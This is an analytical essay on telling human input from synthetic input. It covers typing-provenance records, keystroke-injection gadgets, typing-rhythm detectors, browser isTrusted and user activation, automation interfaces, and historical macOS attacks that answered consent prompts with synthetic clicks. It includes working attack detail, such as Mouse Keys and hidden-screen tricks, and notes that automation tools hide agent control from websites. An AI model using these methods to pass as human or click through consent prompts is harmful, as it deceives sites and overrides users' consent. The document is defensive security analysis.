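HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can predict without the secret key, S. Its inputs include the number of the key press, a hash of the document so far, the time, the previous delay, and the two areas of the keyboard that the typist's fingers moved between, but not the keys themselves. Someone who invents a typing record without knowing S has a 1 in 2,500 chance of guessing each delay correctly. For 50 key presses, the chance of guessing every delay is (1/2500)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁷⁰.

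In 31,000 trials, Witnessd accepted all 1,000 genuine records and rejected all 30,000 forged ones. This confirms only that the software correctly applies the formula against forgers who lack the key, which already follows from the mathematics. The trials did not test the 50-millisecond rule, for which Condrey gives no error rate. The key is stored on the writer's own computer, where anyone who controls the kernel can copy it and forge a record.

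According to the paper, the verifier has to trust the whole computer if it has no special hardware. With a TPM or a similar chip, Witnessd can tolerate an attacker with administrator rights. To resist an attacker in the kernel, it would need a keyboard that proves its own identity. The aim is to make a critic who calls the document a fake say how and when the author faked it, so that others can test the accusation. Condrey does not claim to prevent forgery.

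An author who asks a chatbot for an essay and retypes it will also get a valid record. The paper acknowledges this and notes that a dishonest organisation could hire typists.

### A device is not a person

All of these systems treat input from a device as a sign that a person is present, but USB gadgets that imitate keyboards can send key presses that nobody typed. One of them, the Rubber Ducky, looks like a memory stick and is sold as a tool for security testing. Windows does not set the injected flag on its key presses, because no program injected them.

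The gadget would also satisfy most of the checks above. Not-a-Bot's attester would detect recent keyboard activity, Witnessd would find every key press in both of its records, and BINDER would accept a connection from the program that received the typing. In their 2026 study of such gadgets, discussed below, Lotto, Marchiori and Conti cite a 2020 warning from the University of California, Los Angeles that a criminal group called FIN7 was targeting American businesses with them.

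An attacker can also mix a malicious device's input with a real user's. *Hacking in the Blind* (Malisa, Kostiainen and colleagues, 2016) studies a small device that someone plugs in between a mouse and a terminal, such as the one a doctor uses to program a pacemaker. The device has no access to the screen, so it infers from the user's movements and clicks which page is probably open. When the user is about to confirm the settings, it quickly changes a value and then lets the confirmation through.

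The researchers tested the attack on 987 people using an imitation pacemaker programmer online. When the device made its change just before the confirmation, the attack succeeded against 90% to 96% of participants, depending on the variant. Whether the change took 10 or 250 milliseconds made no significant difference. When the device instead changed a value while the user was still editing it, the success rate fell to between 37% and 50% for text fields and between 6% and 12% for sliders. None of the participants suspected an attack, and the two who mentioned the changing values blamed a software fault. The participants were not medical staff, who might have been more careful. But in the successful attacks, the terminal received the wrong settings even though a person was present, used a real mouse and intended to click "Confirm".

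One remedy is a keyboard or mouse that shares a secret key with the computer and uses it to protect every message, so that a device between them could not read or change the input. Malisa and colleagues point out that a hospital could not then replace a broken mouse with an ordinary one in an emergency. An attacker could also buy an approved mouse, extract its key and put it in the malicious device. Revoking the stolen key would be hard on terminals without an internet connection.

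### Typing rhythm

If the computer cannot rely on the device, it can check how the device types. The simplest test is speed, since a device can type far faster than any person. An attacker can defeat this test by slowing the device down and varying the delays between keystrokes, so researchers have turned to finer patterns in the timing.

In *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk*, Lotto, Marchiori and Conti (2026) tested how well these patterns separate people from programs. They measured how long each key stays down and how much time passes between releasing one key and pressing the next. Most earlier research on typing rhythm aimed to recognize a particular user, an approach that would treat a colleague at the keyboard as an intruder. Lotto and colleagues wanted a detector that accepts any human. To protect privacy, it receives no record of which keys the person pressed.

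The researchers began with 18,816 recorded typing sessions. For each session, they built artificial versions with the same sequence of keys but timings from one of 12 generators. They then trained five types of detector, from simple statistical models to small neural networks, on windows of 10 to 1,000 key presses.

A detector was almost perfectly accurate on typing from the generator it had trained on, but often much less accurate on typing from others. It had mostly learned the patterns of one generator rather than what makes typing human. Training on a mixture of generators helped. The researchers chose a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and found that accuracy improved little beyond 70 to 100 key presses.

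They report results as ROC-AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen machine sequence as more suspicious than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| How the generator produces timings | Score of the random forest after mixed training |
|---|---|
| Picks random values within the human range | Above 0.9 |
| Reuses recorded human timings with little regard to their order | 0.9 or below |
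| Models how timing depends on the preceding keys | Above 0.9 |
| Uses a neural network trained to imitate human typing | Above 0.9 |

Reused human timings were the hardest to detect, probably because each timing is real and only the order is artificial. The neural networks were the most elaborate generators, but detectors trained on some of the simpler statistical generators also recognised their output.

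The study is a limited guide to practice. Lotto and colleagues split their data by session, not by person, so the same people may appear in both training and testing. This could overstate how well the detector judges people it was not trained on. They also worked from timing data and did not send the artificial typing through a real USB device, which would add small delays.

The score also doesn't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm, which matters a great deal when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human windows, which would be a good result. An office worker who presses 14,000 keys a day produces 200 windows of 70 keys, so the detector would raise two false alarms a day for that worker. A company with 1,000 such workers would get 2,000 a day. Even if the detector caught every gadget, almost every alarm would be false. The company could raise the threshold,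 but then it would miss more attacks.

Waiting for 70 key presses also gives the attack time to finish, since a harmful command can be shorter than that. Still, a detector that forces a gadget to type at human speed has some value, because someone at the computer might notice text appearing by itself. At five keys a second, 70 keys take 14 seconds.

The same problem is worse for mouse movement. Some of the systems that Malisa and colleagues reviewed needed 20 clicks or 70 mouse actions to recognise an intruder with few false alarms, and a faster one needed 12 seconds. Their own attack took one or a few clicks and less than a second. Such a check can detect that a stranger has been using the computer for a while, but a single click gives it too little data to determine who made it.

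Websites that want to recognise AI agents face much the same question as Lotto and colleagues, whose artificial typing came from timing generators rather than agents. An agent that inserts a whole paragraph at once leaves no typing rhythm to examine. If it types key by key, the timing comes from the software that generates its key presses, and an update can change that timing suddenly. A detector trained on today's agents could then fail, as the QUACK detectors did on typing from an unfamiliar generator.

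Such a detector would probably also misjudge some people. When someone types using eye control, the on-screen keyboard sets how long each key stays down, so the timing may be as regular as a program's. An unusual rhythm may justify asking for another kind of confirmation, but it is a poor reason to lock someone out.

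## Browsers separate script events from user events, 2010 to 2026

A web page has less evidence about a click's origin than the systems above. Its script cannot check a device record and receives only the event object that the browser prepares. This object has one property that indicates the event's origin, isTrusted. According to Kacmarcik (2014), isTrusted first appeared in a 2010 draft of the web standard for events.

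The mark shows only whether the browser or page script dispatched the event, meaning delivered it to the functions that the page has registered for it. Browsers dispatch many events without user input, such as the trusted load event that a page receives when it finishes loading. A true value therefore does not show whether a person did anything.

Nadel, in *Exploring Event.isTrusted In JavaScript*, compares real and scripted events on a small test page. These are the main cases:

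| What happens | Event | isTrusted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person clicks a button with a mouse | click | true | The browser dispatches the event |
| Script creates a click and sends it with dispatchEvent() | click | false | Script dispatches the event |
| Script calls element.click() | click | false | The standard makes an exception |
| Script calls element.focus() | focus | true | The browser moves the focus and reports the change |

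Calling requestSubmit() from a script also produced a trusted submit event in Nadel's test, so checking isTrusted on that event doesn't show whether a person pressed the button.

A script also cannot save a real click and reuse it, because the browser sets isTrusted to false on any event sent through dispatchEvent(), including one that was originally trusted.

### Why click() is the exception

When a script calls click() or focus(), the browser dispatches the resulting event, but only the click event is untrusted. Michalski (2014), in *isTrusted in the events generated by the methods*, asked the editors of the HTML standard why. Ian Hickson, then its editor, replied, "Click is not trusted so that it can't open popups." Popup blockers allow a page to open a window when the user clicks something. If click() produced a trusted event, a page could call it on one of its own buttons and open any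 number of windows.

Hickson thought focus() was different because the browser actually moves the focus. A text field loses the focus whether the user clicks elsewhere or script calls focus() on another field. A fake event would report a loss of focus that hadn't happened, so it should be untrusted. Hickson then reviewed the six events from which a page could open a popup, including submit and reset, and closed two remaining gaps that could have let script trigger one.

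Existing browser behavior also shaped the rule. The W3C's bug tracker received a request in 2012 to make click() produce an untrusted event, partly because Opera and Firefox already worked that way. Michalski noted that Internet Explorer 11 instead reported such events as trusted. Kacmarcik didn't know the original motive for the exception and called it weird.

Kacmarcik was puzzled that an untrusted click still has its normal effect. If a script calls click() on a link, the browser follows the link. The standard kept this behaviour for compatibility with older pages, although it tells browsers to ignore most other untrusted events. isTrusted therefore labels a click without blocking it. The page's own functions also run, unless they check the property and stop.

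The question came up again when Ito (2016) was unsure how strictly to read the standard's phrase "dispatched by the user agent", meaning the browser, and leaned towards saying that the browser does not dispatch click() events. Van Kesteren looked for a simple rule and found none. One option was to trust any event that occurred while no script was running, but browsers must also trust certain events that report changes a script is making to the page. Another was to trust every event the browser dispatched, but that would include click() events.

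Michalski had wanted something more informative than a single true or false. He suggested a set of bits that would distinguish events that script created, events that resulted from methods such as focus(), and events that came directly from the user. Van Kesteren saw what was missing too, but worried that telling a page whether a user action lay behind a call to focus() might reveal too much to a malicious one. (The agentInvoked property, discussed below, is a later attempt to add such information for AI agents.)

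### Script could once override the property

*Make Event.isTrusted Unforgeable*, by dhtmlkitchen, showed that a script could fake the read-only isTrusted property in early versions of Firefox. The script created a click event, defined its own isTrusted property on it that always returned true, and dispatched the event. The new property hid the original, so any function on the page that checked isTrusted got true for a scripted click.

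dhtmlkitchen reported this as a security hole, fearing that websites would use it to open popups. A test showed that they couldn't. Firefox's popup blocker reads the browser's internal record of the event, which page script cannot reach, and Mozilla closed the report as invalid.

About two years later, a commenter reopened the issue on behalf of banks. Some malware can add JavaScript to a bank's page but cannot replace the bank's own code. A bank that wants its code to detect clicks generated by the added script needs an isTrusted property that the script can't override. The standard now makes the property "unforgeable", meaning scripts cannot redefine it on a real event. Firefox adopted this in version 27. In Internet Explorer, scripts could still override the property in 2015.

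### Chrome adopts a property with a misleading name

Buchanan (2015), in *Intent to Implement and Ship*, proposed adding the isTrusted property to Chrome. Developers of WebKit, the engine behind Safari, had wondered in 2012 what its use case was, and few sites seemed to need it. One participant in Michalski's discussion had found no mention of the property in a 2013 sample of 102,000 pages.

In the debate over Buchanan's proposal, one participant argued that the isTrusted property would protect a "Purchase" button, because the page could detect and ignore an untrusted click from a malicious script. Adam Barth, another Chromium developer, replied that the attacker would control the environment in which the page's code runs. The malicious script could replace addEventListener, the function a page uses to register for events, and then pass the page's code an invented object whose isTrusted property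 is true. The rule against redefining the property doesn't apply to this object because it is not a real event.

This attack works only if the malicious script runs before the page registers its click handler. The isTrusted check might give the bank in the Firefox discussion some protection if malware adds its script later. But a bank can't control when the script runs, so Barth's conclusion that isTrusted is too unreliable for security decisions seems right for ordinary pages.

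Extensions are in a better position because Chrome runs their scripts in isolated worlds, separate JavaScript environments that share the page's contents but not its functions and variables. A page cannot replace an extension's copy of addEventListener, so the extension can rely on isTrusted to distinguish the page's fake events from the browser's own. Buchanan made the proposal for one such extension, Google's Password Alert, which warns people who type their Google password into another site. The same check is also relevant to the forged click in Claude for Chrome, discussed below.

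Several people in the discussion disliked the name "isTrusted". Rick Byers of the Chromium project suggested that "isNotDispatchedByScript" would describe the property better, and Barth feared that the existing name would lead people to overestimate the property. They kept the name when they shipped the property because other browsers already used it.

Another developer, Fady Samuel, asked whether Chrome could also set isTrusted to false for input that a program had generated on Android. A colleague told him that Android provided no way to recognise such input. Byers would not have wanted the change even if it had been possible, because the standard's definition concerns only events that script dispatches. The developers left the task of separating hardware input from synthetic input to the operating system.

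### How user activation works

For popups and similar features, browsers rely on *user activation*, a state recording that the user has interacted with a page. The rules are in *User interaction*, a chapter of the HTML standard, which browser makers maintain through WHATWG. The current rules grew out of the proposal *User Activation v2*, which shipped in Chrome 72.

Activation begins with a trusted event of certain types. Nguyen (2023), in a WebKit bug report, quotes the list:

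- pressing a key, except Esc and shortcuts that the browser reserves for itself
- pressing a mouse button
- lifting a finger or pen from the screen

Moving the mouse and scrolling don't count as user activation, because people may do either without meaning to interact with the page, as MDN's *Transient activation* explains. Chromium already treats some gamepad presses as activation, and in July 2026 Jesup proposed adding this to the standard.

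The list includes pressing the mouse button but not the click event, which comes only after the user releases the button. By the time a page's click function runs, the browser has already activated the page. In Firefox's code, the test for user interaction starts by rejecting every untrusted event, so no event that a script creates can pass it.

The browser stores the time of the latest activation for each window. Call this time L, the current time t and the browser's time limit D. The window can then be in two states:

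- *Sticky activation* means that the user has interacted with the page at some point: t ≥ L.
- *Transient activation* means that the user has done so recently: L ≤ t < L + D.

L starts at positive infinity, so both conditions are false until the user first presses something. After that, sticky activation stays true as long as the page exists, while transient activation expires. WHATWG expects D to be a few seconds at most, so that the user can connect the page's behaviour with what they just did. Chrome still set D to five seconds in June 2025, according to an updated blog post by Eric (2020).

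Some features also *consume* the activation. When a page uses one, the browser sets L to negative infinity. Transient activation is then false, because no current time is earlier than negative infinity plus a few seconds, but sticky activation remains true. The user must press a key or click again before the page can use such a feature again.

WebKit's *The User Activation API* gives examples of features that depend on each state. Web Audio, which plays sound, needs only sticky activation. Sharing content with another application, starting a payment and asking for permission to show notifications all need transient activation and consume it. Other features need transient activation but don't consume it, so a page can use them several times without another click. The standard has a separate state for features that could interfere with the Back button. This state has no time limit, but a page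 can use it only once per interaction.

Many pages contain frames, which show other pages inside them, often from another website. A click in one frame activates that frame and the pages that contain it. It also activates the frames inside it that come from the same site, but not frames from other sites elsewhere on the page. Consuming the activation uses it up in every frame. Otherwise a malicious site could nest many frames inside one another and open a popup from each after a single click.

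### A page tries to open a popup

Suppose a page has a "Show map" button, and the function attached to it calls window.open() to open the map in a new window. The browser's limit is five seconds. The times below are in seconds since the page loaded.

| What happens | L at the time of the call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At 2, script calls window.open() on its own | +∞ | Blocked |
| At 4, script calls click() on the button, whose function calls window.open() | +∞ | Blocked |
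| At 10, the user presses the mouse button on "Show map", and the function calls window.open() at 10.1 | 10 | The map opens, and L becomes −∞ |
| At 10.2, the function calls window.open() again | −∞ | Blocked |
| At 20, the user clicks again, but the function first downloads data for six seconds | 20 | Blocked, because 26 is later than 25 |

In the second row, the button's function runs because an untrusted click still reaches it, and only the popup fails. The case in the last row is a problem for developers. WebKit describes a page that fetches a large file over a slow connection and then can't share it because the activation has expired, and adds that the standards groups had not found a solution.

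Errors in the other direction are easier for a site to exploit. Activation applies to the whole window, so the user need not have clicked "Show map". A page can wait until the user dismisses a cookie notice or types a letter into a form, and then open an advertisement. Eric calls user activation a weak protection for reasons like this. Not-a-Bot's attester had the same weakness.

Some features require the user's consent as well as activation. A page can request permission to show notifications only after a click, and the user must then answer the browser's consent prompt.

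### Automation produces trusted events

Developers who want to test the "Show map" button automatically can't use click(), because the browser would block the popup. They need the browser itself to dispatch the events.

WebDriver lets a separate program generate trusted input events in a browser. Under the W3C's specification, the browser runs a small HTTP server and carries out the commands that the program sends to it. To click a button on a page, the program sends a series of actions: move the pointer to these coordinates, press the left mouse button, release it. The browser itself dispatches the events that a mouse would have caused, so isTrusted is true and the press activates the page.

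Browser makers depend on real input to test activation itself. One of their shared tests, WPT's *Test for click activation trigger*, loads scripts that let a test request this input from the browser. WHATWG has also defined an optional WebDriver command that reports whether a window has transient activation and then consumes it. Developers can use it to check how a page behaves when activation runs out at a bad moment.

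WebKit can give user activation to an automation script without any key press or click. According to Nguyen's bug report, WebKit's developers changed it in September 2023 so that only the events on the standard's list would activate a page, but the change broke something else and they withdrew it. The version they adopted a year later lets some automation scripts run with user activation.

The Chrome DevTools Protocol offers similar control over Chrome. It is the interface through which Chrome's developer tools and many automation programs communicate with the browser, and Chromium defines a group of commands in it for input. Chromium's code for these commands handles a click as follows:

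1. The program sends a command to dispatch a mouse event, with the type "mousePressed", the coordinates and the button.
2. Chrome's main process builds the same kind of internal event that it would build for a real mouse, and adds a flag to show that the event came from the developer tools.
3. It forwards the event to the renderer, which dispatches it to the page as a trusted event.
4. The program sends a second command with the type "mouseReleased", and the page receives the click.

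The program can also label the event as pen input and set a pressure between 0 and 1 and a tilt of up to 90 degrees, so these values are weak evidence that someone used a real pen. Another command inserts a whole text at once, the way an input method for Chinese or Japanese inserts finished characters.

Mouse events from these commands reach only the contents of the page, not Chrome's toolbar or permission prompts. A program can therefore use the commands to press an "Allow" button that a website has drawn, but not the one in Chrome's own camera prompt. A click from SendInput can reach both buttons. Key presses are less strictly confined to the page, because Chromium lets some programs pass a shortcut on to the browser if the page doesn't handle it.

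### Extensions and the debugger interface

An extension can also send these commands through the chrome.debugger API. Daniel (2023), in *Add support for emitting isTrusted=true events from the chrome extension content script*, asked Chromium's developers for an easier way to emit events with isTrusted set to true. Daniel was building an extension for people who control the browser by means other than a mouse and keyboard, which turned their actions into mouse and keyboard events. Because the extension's script dispatched those events, isTrusted was false and websites mostly ignored them.

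Dave Tapuska, a Chromium developer, pointed to chrome.debugger. Daniel confirmed that it was the only method that produced trusted events, but objected that it starts a debugging session, which has nothing to do with offering someone another way to click. Daniel instead proposed a new permission that users would grant to an extension so that its scripts could dispatch trusted events. Daniel argued that Google reviews extensions before publishing them and already lets them request much more sensitive access.

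Billy Bradley, another participant, went further and suggested that browsers trust every event from an extension's script. A malicious extension can already record what the user types and insert its own code into pages, so trusted clicks would add little to its power. Bradley also argued that an extension is part of the user agent because it extends the browser.

Tapuska answered that this would redefine isTrusted. The property records whether the browser or JavaScript called dispatchEvent(), and an extension's script is JavaScript. Tapuska preferred a separate interface that an extension could use only with permission. Bradley conceded that this might be the best solution.

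By the end, both sides accepted an injection permission in some form. Their difficulty was that the existing one is too broad. An extension that only needs to click for a disabled user has to ask for control of the debugger, and the user has to decide whether to grant all of that for a click. Bradley was probably right that a malicious extension would gain little from trusted clicks. But an attacker might exploit a security flaw in a well-meant extension to make trusted clicks, and a narrow permission would limit the damage.

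### navigator.webdriver and the "Evil Bit"

Since isTrusted is true for automated clicks, a page cannot use it to recognise automation. The W3C's specification provides another property, navigator.webdriver, which is true while the browser is under remote control. This property applies to the whole browser rather than to individual events, so it stays true even if a person takes over the mouse during an automated session.

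The specification calls navigator.webdriver "complementary to the Evil Bit", an April Fools' joke from 2003 proposing that attackers set a certain bit in their network traffic so that firewalls could recognise it as evil. Only honest attackers would comply, and navigator.webdriver likewise depends on the cooperation of whoever controls the browser.

Chromium's developers made the same comparison when *Intent to Implement & Ship* (Shekyan, 2017) proposed adding the property to Chrome. One of them expected attackers to compile their own browser without it. Philip Jägenstedt thought they wouldn't need to, since a script could delete the property before the page checked it. Another participant feared that website operators would feel safer than they were.

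Shekyan agreed that the property was "not a protection from anything". Websites that try to stop automated account creation already check for many signs of automation, often at some expense. A site can skip the remaining checks when the property is true, which means that a program controls the browser. It still has to run them all when the value is false, because a program may be hiding its control. Jägenstedt also doubted that enough automated browsers would cooperate to save much work. The commit message for the Firefox version, Mozilla's *Bug 1169290*, makes the more modest case that a page can behave differently during a test.

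The property can be false even when nobody is hiding anything. According to MDN's *Navigator*, Chrome sets it to true in three situations:

- someone starts Chrome with the option for automation
- someone starts Chrome in headless mode, which shows no window
- someone starts Chrome with remote debugging on port 0, which lets Chrome choose the port

A program that connects to Chrome on a fixed debugging port, or an extension that uses chrome.debugger, can send trusted clicks to a page while navigator.webdriver remains false.

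A 2019 proposal on the forum of the WICG, a W3C group for early ideas, would have narrowed the gap for extensions by having Chrome set the property to true as soon as an extension's script dispatched a synthetic event. The proposal didn't cover events dispatched by a script that the extension had inserted into the page.

Makers of automation tools may now have less reason to cooperate. DataDome's *How Browser Vendors Are Quietly Making Automation Harder to Detect* reports that since June 2025, Microsoft's widely used automation framework Playwright has set the property to false when an AI agent is in control, but left it true in ordinary tests. DataDome sells bot detection and has an interest in showing that simple checks fail, but anyone can repeat its check of Playwright. If the report is accurate, websites can now use the property to detect a developer's test but not an agent browsing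 for someone, which many of them would care about more.

### Chromium's flag for debugger input

Chromium does mark individual clicks that come from the DevTools Protocol, using kFromDebugger, the flag in step 2 above. The flag is one bit in the field that also records whether Shift or Ctrl is down. According to an older version of Chromium's header file, it shows that the developer tools injected the event.

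Despite the flag's name, Chromium's input code uses it for bookkeeping. When a program sends a click command, Chrome reports success only after the renderer acknowledges the event. If the user presses a real mouse button at about the same time, the renderer acknowledges that event too, and Chrome must tell the two acknowledgements apart. It therefore ignores any acknowledgement without the flag and matches the others to the waiting commands in order. The header file includes a note to remove the flag once Chromium has a better way to do this, but version 139 still used it.

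Even inside the browser, kFromDebugger would be a poor test for synthetic input. Chromium's own code for generating mouse events sets the flag only if the request came from the developer tools. A click from SendInput wouldn't have it either. Firefox has a comparable internal flag, which Mozilla uses for events it generates in tests.

Web pages almost certainly can't read kFromDebugger. Chromium's code for sending and acknowledging the events does not pass it to page script, and the standard event object has no property for it. On a web page, isTrusted is true for clicks from either a mouse or the debugger, although Chrome has a record that distinguishes them.

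A page may still be able to detect a debugger click from its coordinates. Chromium's code gives such a click the same coordinates on the screen as within the page. In an ordinary window, the tabs and toolbar sit above the page, so a real click has a larger vertical coordinate on the screen than in the page. If no later step corrects the coordinates, a script on the page could treat matching values as a sign of a synthetic click, though a real click in full screen can also produce them.

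Websites have used another side effect to detect the DevTools connection itself. According to DataDome, a page could create an error object with a hidden function that ran whenever something read the object's details. Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, read those details to prepare a preview for the developer tools, so the function ran only if a program had connected. Google stopped this with two changes to V8 in May 2025, and DataDome reports that the developer who made them mentioned such detection as one of the misuses they would prevent.

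## macOS prompts learn to refuse synthetic clicks, 2011 to 2026

Browsers rely on the operating system to distinguish hardware input from synthetic input. macOS had to make this distinction for its own consent prompts because, by 2011, malware was answering them in the user's place.

In 2011, a program called DevilRobber copied passwords from the keychain, where macOS encrypts and stores a user's passwords and private keys. macOS shows a prompt before releasing them. Objective-See's *Synthetic Reality* (2018), by the Mac security researcher Patrick Wardle, describes how DevilRobber got past the prompt with a few commands in AppleScript, a language that lets one program control another. One script requested the whole keychain, while a second ran 300 times in a row to press the button that allowed access.

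The adware Genieo posted mouse events instead. When it installed itself as a Safari extension, a prompt appeared. Genieo looked up the prompt's position on the screen, then posted a move to the button, a press and a release. FruitFly, which came to light in early 2017 but was more than ten years old, gave a remote attacker numbered commands for moving the pointer, clicking and typing. When FruitFly clicked "Allow" on a keychain prompt, a person, the attacker, had decided to click it.

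Other programs avoided the prompt by writing the answer into the database where macOS stores permissions. *The Mouse is Mightier than the Sword* (Wardle, 2018) gives the example of Dropbox, whose installer added Dropbox to the list of programs that may control the Mac. The malware ColdRoot contained commands to do the same. While programs could change the database this way, there was little point in making prompts refuse synthetic clicks. Apple closed this route with System Integrity Protection, which prevents even programs with administrator rights from changing the database.

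### The checks in High Sierra

Apple started with the keychain, fixing a flaw in 2015 (CVE-2015-5943) that let programs click on keychain prompts. Apple's *About the security content of OS X El Capitan 10.11.1* describes the fix as "disabling synthetic clicks for keychain access windows". macOS High Sierra, released in 2017, had three broader checks, which Wardle pieced together from system logs and disassembled code.

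The first is the Accessibility permission. Before a program can press another program's buttons through AppleScript, a background process checks the permissions database for the user's approval, which the user must give by hand in the system settings. The prompt for this approval also rejects synthetic clicks, since a program could otherwise use them to grant itself the permission.

macOS also checks mouse and keyboard events that a program posts directly. If an event is headed for a protected window and its sender lacks a right called hid-control, macOS blocks the event and writes "Sender is prohibited from synthesizing events" in the log.

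The remaining check uses the sender's process number, which macOS records in each event. A protected window accepts a click only if this number is 0, which stands for the system itself, or the number of the window's own process. A click from a real mouse has the number 0 because the system delivers it. In one of Wardle's logs, process 899 tried to click in a window that belonged to process 828, and macOS dropped the click.

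The rule lets hardware clicks through because it tests whether the system sent the event, but the system also sends events that no device produced.

### Mouse Keys turns a key press into a click

Mouse Keys is a macOS feature that lets people use the keyboard as a mouse. While it is on, the numeric keypad moves the pointer and the 5 key clicks. In 2017 Wardle used it to get past the keychain prompt:

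1. The attacking program opens the settings for Mouse Keys and switches the feature on with an ordinary synthetic click. macOS accepts this click because Apple protected only certain windows, such as security prompts, and the settings for Mouse Keys were not among them.
2. The program requests the contents of the keychain, and the prompt appears.
3. The program moves the pointer to "Allow" and posts a synthetic press of the 5 key.
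4. macOS converts the key press into a mouse click. Since the system created this click, its process number is 0.
5. The prompt accepts the click.

Malware can use a key press to make process 0 send a click. Apple's check missed this because it examined the sender of the click rather than the key press that caused it. Apple seems to have reasoned that because ordinary malware cannot send an event as process 0, malware could not be responsible for an event from process 0.

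Wardle released a video of the attack on 25 September 2017, according to eWeek's *Apple Updates macOS High Sierra With Patches for Two Critical Flaws*, and Apple fixed the flaw, CVE-2017-7150, on 5 October. Apple described the fix as "requiring the user password when prompting for keychain access". This is more secure than any check on the click, because malware that can fake a click still doesn't know the password. Langweg and Kristiansen's bank customers were safe for the same reason, since the malware didn't have their list of codes. But Apple could hardly require a password every time an application requested the user's location, so macOS still had to check whether clicks on other prompts were synthetic.

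### macOS repairs a malformed click

One of those prompts guarded kernel extensions, add-ons that run inside the core of the operating system. macOS already required administrator rights and a signature from an approved developer to load one. But an attacker with those rights could still load another company's signed extension that had a known security flaw, and exploit the flaw to run code in the kernel. High Sierra therefore also asked the user to approve each new extension.

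Wardle accidentally found a way to click this prompt while testing Apple's fix for Mouse Keys. A synthetic click normally consists of a press and a release. Wardle had copied the line of code for the press and forgotten to change the copy, so the program posted two presses. macOS changed the second press into a release instead of discarding it, even though a real mouse button can't be pressed twice without a release in between.

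In Objective-See's published event log, the mouse press has the attacking program's process ID, 951, while the release has 0. The prompt accepted the click, and macOS loaded the extension. The button evidently responded to the release, although Wardle doesn't explain why that was enough.

The log also shows that macOS still had some record of the event's origin. Each event has a separate field for its source state, and Wardle takes a value of 0 to mean that the event is synthetic. Both events had that value, including the release that macOS had repaired, so a prompt that checked this field would have refused the click. Attackers might then have tried to forge the field, since Apple's interface lets a program choose a source state when it creates an event.

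### How a re-emitted event loses its origin

In both attacks, a trusted part of macOS received a synthetic event, created a new event from it and sent that under the system's own number. This kind of mark identifies only the latest sender, so any component that rebuilds an event erases the evidence of its origin unless programmers have made it copy that evidence to the new event.

This also happens in software that works as designed. For example, Chrome turns a click from SendInput into a trusted event, and the X server turns an XTEST request into an unmarked key press. Apple mistakenly treated the last sender of an event as evidence of who sent it originally.

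A system could prevent this by having each new event inherit the origin of the event that caused it. If someone pressed 5 on a real keypad, the click from Mouse Keys would count as hardware input. If a program posted the key press, the click would remain synthetic. An event with several causes would take the origin of the least trusted one. Every component that handles the events would have to follow the rule, because a single one that doesn't could pass synthetic events to the others as hardware input.

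Inheritance would also shut out anyone who uses Mouse Keys through an on-screen keyboard, because a strict prompt would refuse every resulting click.

The alternative is to block unauthorised events where programs insert them, before any other component can convert them. The form of a converted event then matters less. Apple moved to this approach in 2018, after Wardle had shown that some prompts had no protection.

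### Prompts with no check

On a fully updated High Sierra system, the prompts for access to the user's location, contacts and calendar accepted ordinary synthetic clicks. Wardle could answer them without Mouse Keys or a malformed click, and he wondered why Apple showed them at all. Apple's mistake was to let windows accept synthetic input by default, which left each new prompt open to attack until somebody remembered to protect it.

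Prompts from other companies' security software had the same problem. Wardle describes a program called Unsecure that found the alert window of the firewall Little Snitch, counted 587 points across and 340 down from its corner, and clicked there. Developers of such tools had to write their own checks:

- BlockBlock, Wardle's tool for detecting software that installs itself permanently, ignores a click unless it comes from the system, from an administrator's process or from a program that Apple has signed.
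- Little Snitch checks the source state as well as the process number, and makes an exception for the two Apple programs that handle screen sharing.

BlockBlock's rule accepts clicks from process 0, so it would also accept a click from Mouse Keys. Little Snitch's exception for screen sharing lets a technician answer an alert from another computer, but an attacker who gains control of screen sharing can answer it too.

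All these attacks are visible on screen, and a user who saw the pointer move to "Allow" by itself would know something was wrong. Wardle's solution was to have the malware dim the screen to zero brightness. The display then looks off, but prompts still appear and buttons still work. The malware can wait to dim the screen until nobody has touched the keyboard or mouse for 60 seconds, or until the display is about to sleep anyway.

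Not-a-Bot's attester requires a recent key press or click from a hardware device. A similar rule for prompts would refuse a synthetic click made while the user was away. Malware could wait until the user came back, but it would then have to click while someone was probably looking at the screen. The rule would therefore be more useful for prompts than it was for email, which malware can send without showing anything.

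### Mojave requires permission to post events

Mojave, which followed High Sierra in September 2018, reversed the default of allowing synthetic events. According to Objective-See, it ignores them everywhere unless the user has authorised the program that sends them. Wardle called this "clearly the right approach", though he expected it to break many legitimate applications.

After the change, macOS required programs to have permission to inject input, instead of blocking synthetic clicks only at certain windows. This protected the unguarded privacy prompts and the alerts of other companies' tools without changes to each window. It also stopped both earlier attacks at their first step, because an unauthorised program could no longer post the key press for Mouse Keys or the two presses that macOS had turned into a click.

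Makers of remote support software had to ask customers for permission to control their Macs. N-able's *macOS security settings* explains that since Mojave, a technician who connects to a Mac can watch the screen but not operate it until the user at the Mac approves. Someone therefore has to visit an unattended Mac once, much as with Windows machines whose administrator prompts appear on the secure desktop.

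### An exempted application carries the malware's click

Apple exempted some existing applications from having to ask for permission. The Eclectic Light Company's *What does the TCC Compatibility database do?* (2018) describes a list of these exemptions, which Mojave loads each time the Mac starts. TCC (Transparency, Consent and Control) is the part of macOS that manages these permissions. The list grants protected functions to specific versions of certain applications, which macOS recognises by their signatures. Apple could update the list without telling the user.

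One entry was for VLC, a popular video player. It allowed versions before 3.1 to post events, provided that VLC's developers had signed them. Wardle, in *A Subtle Code-Signing Issue*, shows how macOS checked this condition. It called a standard function for verifying signatures and passed it the number 7, which combines three options:

| Value | Option |
|---|---|
| 1 | Check the code for every type of processor |
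| 2 | Do not validate the program file |
| 4 | Do not validate the other files in the application |

With the last two options on, the function checked only the application's name, version and signer, not whether anyone had changed its contents since the developers signed it.

VLC made the gap easy to use because it loads any plugin in its own folder with a suitable file name. Wardle wrote a plugin that generated a synthetic click, put it into a copy of VLC and started the copy. The code passed macOS's requirement check, so macOS let the click through to the prompt. The victim didn't need to have VLC, since malware could bring its own altered copy and run it in the background.

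Here the event kept its origin, and macOS correctly identified VLC as the sender. The mistake was to assume that a program with VLC's signature would do only what VLC's developers had written. The security of a permission to inject events depends on how well the system can recognise the program that holds it.

Wardle told SecurityWeek (*Hackers Can Bypass macOS Security Features With Synthetic Clicks*, 2019) that the attacker must already be able to run software on the Mac but needs no special privileges. The attack gave access to most of what Mojave's prompts protected, including the microphone, the camera and the user's messages. Sophos News' *Synthetic clicks and the macOS flaw Apple can’t seem to fix* (2019) also linked the flaw to Catalina, which Apple had not yet released.

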